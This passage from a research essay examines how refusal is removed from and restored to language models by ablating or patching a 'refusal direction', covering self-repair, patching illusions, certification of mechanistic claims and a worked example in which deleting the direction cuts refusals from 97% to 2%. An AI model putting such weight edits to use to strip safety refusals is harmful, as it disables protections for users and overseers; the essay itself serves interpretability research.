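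Setting the projection at that same place to its average for answers lowered refusals by only 6 points, while projecting the direction out at every layer and token lowered them by 45. An experiment at a single site can therefore greatly understate how much the model relies on a direction. The model had been told to give these refusals, so the size of these effects may differ for harmful requests.

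### When other components make up for a loss

Removing a component can have little effect if later components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences. For each layer, they compared how much the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer with how far that score falls when they ablate the layer. The fall was usually smaller than the layer's own contribution, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

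Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score. One inactive component is therefore weak evidence that the function it serves is inactive, as with the reserve refusal features that seemed to switch on in Gemma.

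Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single attention heads as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In experiments, self-repair occurred in several model families, but its size varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's lost contribution. An average over prompts can therefore hide many cases in which nothing compensated.

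Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step rather than from any backup component. This step divides the residual stream by its size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so dividing by that smaller size makes the remaining contributions larger. For example, scaling up an answer's score of 10 by 2% adds 0.2.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from components that already oppose each other in the intact model. Suppose one component adds 5 to a refusal score and a later one always subtracts 60% of that, leaving a net contribution of 2. Deleting the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5. No other component has taken over the deleted one's role, but the smaller drop makes it look as if 60% of the loss was repaired.

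Such opposition seems to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found it in five of seven model families running normally on ordinary text. The vectors that consecutive layers wrote had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the later layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier one's output.

Unlike a counterweight, a backup gives an edited model another way to refuse. Researchers could tell the two apart by ablating the later component in the original model. The refusal score should rise if that component is a counterweight and change little if it is a dormant backup.

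Compensation can also hinder attempts to restore refusal. Yin and colleagues mention self-repair as a limit on what they could achieve by ablating the heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models.

### Restorations that create their own pathway

A restoration test can also succeed for the wrong reason, by producing refusals through a route that the model never used. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x) and the output is

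0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third unit carries the signal.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the patch didn't change the unit that normally carries the signal. The patch moved information from the disconnected unit into the dormant one.

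Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model chooses between two names. Patching one direction among the hidden units of an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

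They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this problem. A signal can travel past an MLP through the residual stream, so a patch inside the MLP can open a second path beside the real one. But at a given token, the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers pass on, so nothing can go around a patch there. Patching a direction they found in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, or 127.5% without the direction's disconnected part. A reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name. Che and Li cite this argument to defend their own edits. It also applies to the Qwen experiment in which restoring one residual stream projection recovered most of the refusal score.

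In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information. They also object that the check for disconnected parts can reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, the third unit does carry the signal, yet when they apply the check to it, the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8.

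The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the correct direction does worse on this check. If the remaining part of each direction is rescaled to length 1, both patches give 5. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this small network, though the remaining parts can differ in more ways in a model with hundreds of dimensions.

A residual stream patch can still produce a state that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle. If the radius is 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are ordinary activations, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that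 are normally inactive. Restoring a refusal projection to its original level therefore guarantees a natural value along that direction, but the full activation may still be one that no input would produce.

### What a finite experiment can certify

Behaviour alone doesn't show which mechanism a model uses, even if no one has edited the model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Larger models also differed. To recall a country's capital, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed two attention heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each needed three.

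He and colleagues work out when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. The obstacle is the nearest falsifier, the mechanism that would make the claim false while producing the most similar results. They measure how well each trial separates the two, using the best mix of experiments available:

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ · KL(Pₐ, P′ₐ)

Here wₐ is the share of trials that use experiment a, θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim, and Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of each result under the true mechanism and under θ′. KL is the average log-likelihood ratio per trial in favour of the true mechanism. A certificate that has an error rate of α and is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average.

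For example, suppose that restoring a signal makes an edited model refuse 80% of the time, and the claim is that it does so more than half the time. The nearest falsifier refuses exactly 50% of the time, so

D* = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193

With α = 0.05, the minimum is 3.0/0.193, or about 16 trials. To show that the model refuses more than 75% of the time, the minimum is about 428 trials.

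If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough to tell the two cases apart. Suppose two edited models give every answer with the same probabilities, but one has lost the later layers' response to the refusal signal and the other has lost only the signal. Output tests can't distinguish them. After a complete directional edit, the projection can't either, because it is zero in both.

### Showing that some direction controls refusal, or that none does

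He and colleagues applied their method to refusal in instruction-tuned models. Their candidate directions were differences of means at each of the last five prompt tokens, in every layer except the last. They tested whether removing at least one candidate stops the model refusing more than 90% of harmful requests, and whether adding at least one makes it refuse more than 90% of harmless ones. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a set phrase.

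| Model | Harmful requests refused | With a direction removed | Harmless requests refused | With a direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7% | 1.4% | 7.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 97.9% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% |

Certifying the removal claim took 120 to 200 trials per model, and certifying the addition claim took 120 to 886. The final rates come from all 572 harmful and 1,000 harmless test requests. Because He and colleagues recorded only whether a refusal phrase appeared, the removal figures don't rule out incoherent answers. The addition results make it much less plausible that the directions affect refusal only by damaging the model.

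A certificate establishes only its literal claim, which can be weaker than it seems. SmolLM2 360M also passed the removal test at the 90% threshold after 120 trials, but the unmodified model refused only 6.1% of harmful requests, so it would have met the threshold with nothing removed. An edited model that refuses 2% of requests would also pass, whatever direction the researcher removed.

One successful example is enough to prove that some direction can produce refusal. To claim that a refusal mechanism is gone, researchers have to rule out every direction or combination of components that could still produce refusal, and there are infinitely many possible directions.

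Restoration tests can rule out a finite list of candidates. If a candidate restores refusal on none of 29 independent prompts, the formula for an output test with no refusals puts its true success rate below 10% with 95% confidence. Testing 155 candidates this way takes 4,495 trials. The error rate needs no correction for the length of the list, because a false claim that no candidate works would pass only if the test wrongly ruled out one that does.

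He and colleagues certified a claim of this kind for two SmolLM2 models. There were 155 candidate directions in the smaller model and 115 in the larger, and none of them, when added, made the model refuse half of the harmless requests. Yet the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, refused 47.9% of harmful requests with no direction added, so it had some way of refusing that none of the 115 directions could reliably trigger. Even a certified failure to induce refusal therefore doesn't show that a model has no refusal mechanism.

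### A worked case

In an invented example, a researcher deletes the refusal direction from every matrix that writes to a model's residual stream. Refusals on 300 harmful prompts fall from 97% to 2%. The projection onto the direction is zero, and a probe trained before the edit performs at chance, but one trained after it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.95. The sparse autoencoder features labeled as refusal features do not activate, and the attribution graph has no refusal path. The researcher then restores only the projection onto the refusal direction at a middle layer, using its value in the original model on the same prompt, and refusals return to 80%.

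| Reading | Sense of "removed" | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals down to 2% | Behavioural | Good evidence, for prompts like those tested |
| Zero projection | Mechanism | Only that the signal along this direction is gone |
| Old probe at chance | Mechanism | Little beyond the zero projection |
| Fresh probe at 0.95 | Mechanism | The model still represents harm, which is not evidence that it can refuse |
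| Listed features silent | Mechanism | Little beyond the zero projection |
| No refusal path in the graph | Mechanism | Little beyond the silent features |
| Refusals back to 80% | Mechanism and permanence | Evidence against both: later layers can still produce refusals |

The zero projection, the failed old probe, the silent features and the missing path are not independent findings. If the old probe relied mainly on the deleted direction, and the refusal features also read it, then all four results follow from the edit. A reader who counted each as separate evidence favouring a missing mechanism by 3 to 1 would wrongly multiply them to get 81 to 1.

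The four readings can't show whether the later layers have lost the ability to refuse. As a control, a researcher can leave the original model's weights unchanged and project the direction out of its activations while it runs. This has the same effect as the weight edit, so all four readings come out the same. But nothing is missing from this model, because it refuses again as soon as the projection stops.

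The output test, the fresh probe and the restoration test each provide separate information, because the edit didn't fix their results in advance. If the fresh probe beats a classifier that uses surface cues, the model probably hasn't lost its ability to recognise harm.

The restoration recovered (80 − 2)/(97 − 2), or 82%, of the lost refusals by Che and Li's formula. Two controls would make this result more convincing. The model should still answer harmless prompts when the coordinate is set to its original values for those prompts, and a change of equal size along a random direction should have little effect. In a different experiment, *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) restored a shift along the refusal direction and brought refusal back in 11 of 13 selected cases, compared with 1 of 13 for a random direction.

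The restored values came from the original model, which therefore supplied the information about which prompts to refuse. The test shows that the edited model's later layers respond to the signal, but not that the edited model could produce the signal itself. For the same reason, the evidence against permanence is strongest for someone who still has the original model. An honest report of the finding could read:

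The edited model refused 2% of 300 harmful prompts (95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%), compared with 97% before the edit. The edit deleted the refusal direction, which explains this drop, the zero projection, the old probe's failure, the inactive features and the missing path in the graph. The model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Restoring the original model's projection at one layer brought refusals back to 80%, so the edit removed the signal but left later layers able to turn it into a refusal.
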